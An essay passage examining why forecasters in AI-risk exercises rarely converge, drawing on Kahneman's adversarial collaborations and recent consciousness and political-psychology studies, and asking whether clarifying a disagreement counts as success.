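The 2023 participants expected to learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The organisers thought this was mainly because participants trusted those people's reasons. Kahneman's explanation of political and religious beliefs is less flattering. He says people believe what those they love and trust believe, and find the reasons afterwards.

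These accounts are hard to tell apart, because under both, people would follow their own group and ignore the other. The monthly expert panel is some evidence against a simple version of either, since computer scientists, economists and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. But profession is a poor indicator of whom someone trusts about AI. A better test would show participants someone who had surprisingly changed their mind, along with the reasons, and vary whether that person was on the participants' own side.

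The way organisers chose participants explains part of the 2023 result. The sceptics were chosen because they had kept a low forecast through months of the tournament, so they were unlikely to include anyone easily persuaded by the opposing arguments. Public debates have a similar bias, because their hosts invite people known for a position. However, the tournament's organisers had not chosen people for their disagreement, and its participants also changed their views very little.

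Reputation seems to matter less. The report on the 2023 collaboration used pseudonyms, so participants could have changed their minds without public embarrassment, but few changed them much. Kokotajlo and Cotra have revised their forecast dates in public several times. Reputation may still discourage the largest changes, since it is presumably easier to admit that a date was two years out than that the other camp was right. None of the exercises compared what the same people said in public and in private.

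### What happens in other fields

Scientists seldom give in either, even though they, unlike forecasters, can run experiments to test their disagreements. Kahneman and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, once spent months designing experiments to settle which of them was right about the role of attention in a visual effect. Each time, they agreed beforehand that a certain result would count against one of them, but the loser convincingly explained the result away within minutes of seeing it. Kahneman called this sudden ingenuity the "15 IQ point benefit".

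He did not think either of them was being dishonest. Before the result, a person has to reason forwards from a theory and can easily miss the small extra assumption that would reconcile the theory with an unwelcome outcome. Once the outcome is known, the person can find that assumption much more easily by working backwards. The same thing could happen to a forecaster who sincerely promises to change their mind if AI does a certain task by 2028. Kahneman's later rules for these projects therefore asked both sides to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive, and let each side propose another.

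*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) reports a large test of two theories that ended much as he would have expected. The consortium and both theories' supporters agreed beforehand on what would count as a failure. One theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, and the other predicted lasting synchronised activity at the back while the image was visible. Neither appeared as predicted. The consortium gave no overall verdict, and each side wrote its own interpretation. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), supporters of the first theory have since published their own reading of the data.

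Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Some reported a change in beliefs, but none said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, so they were probably more open-minded than most scholars. A typical project found both sides partly right, so the results did not always justify a bigger change. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, tested whether conservatives or political extremists are slower to update their beliefs. They found very small effects that only partly supported either idea, and concluded that researchers, including themselves, might need to change their minds.

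In at least one clear case, the two sides converged. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), brought together two camps who both expected people to overestimate the share of minority faces in a crowd, but disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live. Language models set out the competing claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined. Two experiments showed that people do overestimate more for such groups, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

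That question was narrow, and the experiments measured exactly what the two camps disagreed about. The AI forecasters had no such experiments. They disagree about a whole course of events, and no experiment today can measure how an economy will respond to AI that doesn't exist yet.

Even where experiments are possible, a test that suits every side may be unimportant to all of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that requiring every theory to make a prediction can lead to a test of something peripheral. The 2023 participants had a similar difficulty, because the questions that mattered most to one group often mattered little to the other.

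### What did move people

The largest changes in forecasts followed events outside the discussions. Of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts in 2023, more credited the public response to GPT-4 than credited the project's own discussions. Cotra and the AI Futures Project later brought their forecast dates forward because AI had improved faster than they expected.

These changes did little to bring the camps closer together, because the same events tended to move everyone in the same direction. Cotra and Erdil, for example, both shortened their timelines after 2023 but remained far apart.

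Arguments had smaller effects, mostly on how sure people were. Besiroglu ended his debate with Clancy less sure of his estimate, and some 2023 participants corrected inconsistencies in their forecasts. These improvements don't show up in the gap between the two sides.

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) had suggested that tournaments could make people more open-minded in polarised debates, where they rarely revise their theories when their predictions fail. But a tournament can do this only once its questions have answers, and the questions the two camps disagree on most won't have answers for years.

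### Is a clearer disagreement good enough?

Many organisers would say that their exercises never needed to change anyone's mind. Borel and Rothschild told listeners that they were looking for common ground, not trying to force agreement. Koçak and colleagues make the case most directly, arguing that knowing which premises a dispute rests on can help policymakers and other observers decide where new evidence would be useful, even if the participants never change their minds.

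Kahneman's favourite collaboration, with the psychologist Gary Klein, was a success of this kind. Kahneman distrusted expert intuition, while Klein admired it. After six or seven years they published *A Failure to Disagree*, which set out three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition. Neither gave up his basic attitude, and they became close friends. But readers could now apply the conditions to a particular firefighter or stockbroker without first deciding whether Kahneman or Klein was right.

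By that standard, the AI exercises have a mixed record. An observer can use the findings that near-term growth is a weak crux for catastrophe and that many economists expect modest growth even from very capable AI. The joint essay was less helpful where it gave no probabilities. If organisers can describe every failure to agree as a clarification, the word means very little. It would be fairer to use it only when an outsider could tell from the result what each side expects and what would count against it.

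The camps' failure to converge also matters more for some decisions than for others. One sceptic in 2023 thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both risks were far too high to accept. If that is right, governments can act on the risk without agreeing on the probability. Disagreements about timing are harder to set aside, because a government that expects AI to transform the economy in three years would have to prepare with its existing institutions, while one that expects the change to take thirty years could build new ones and learn from its mistakes.
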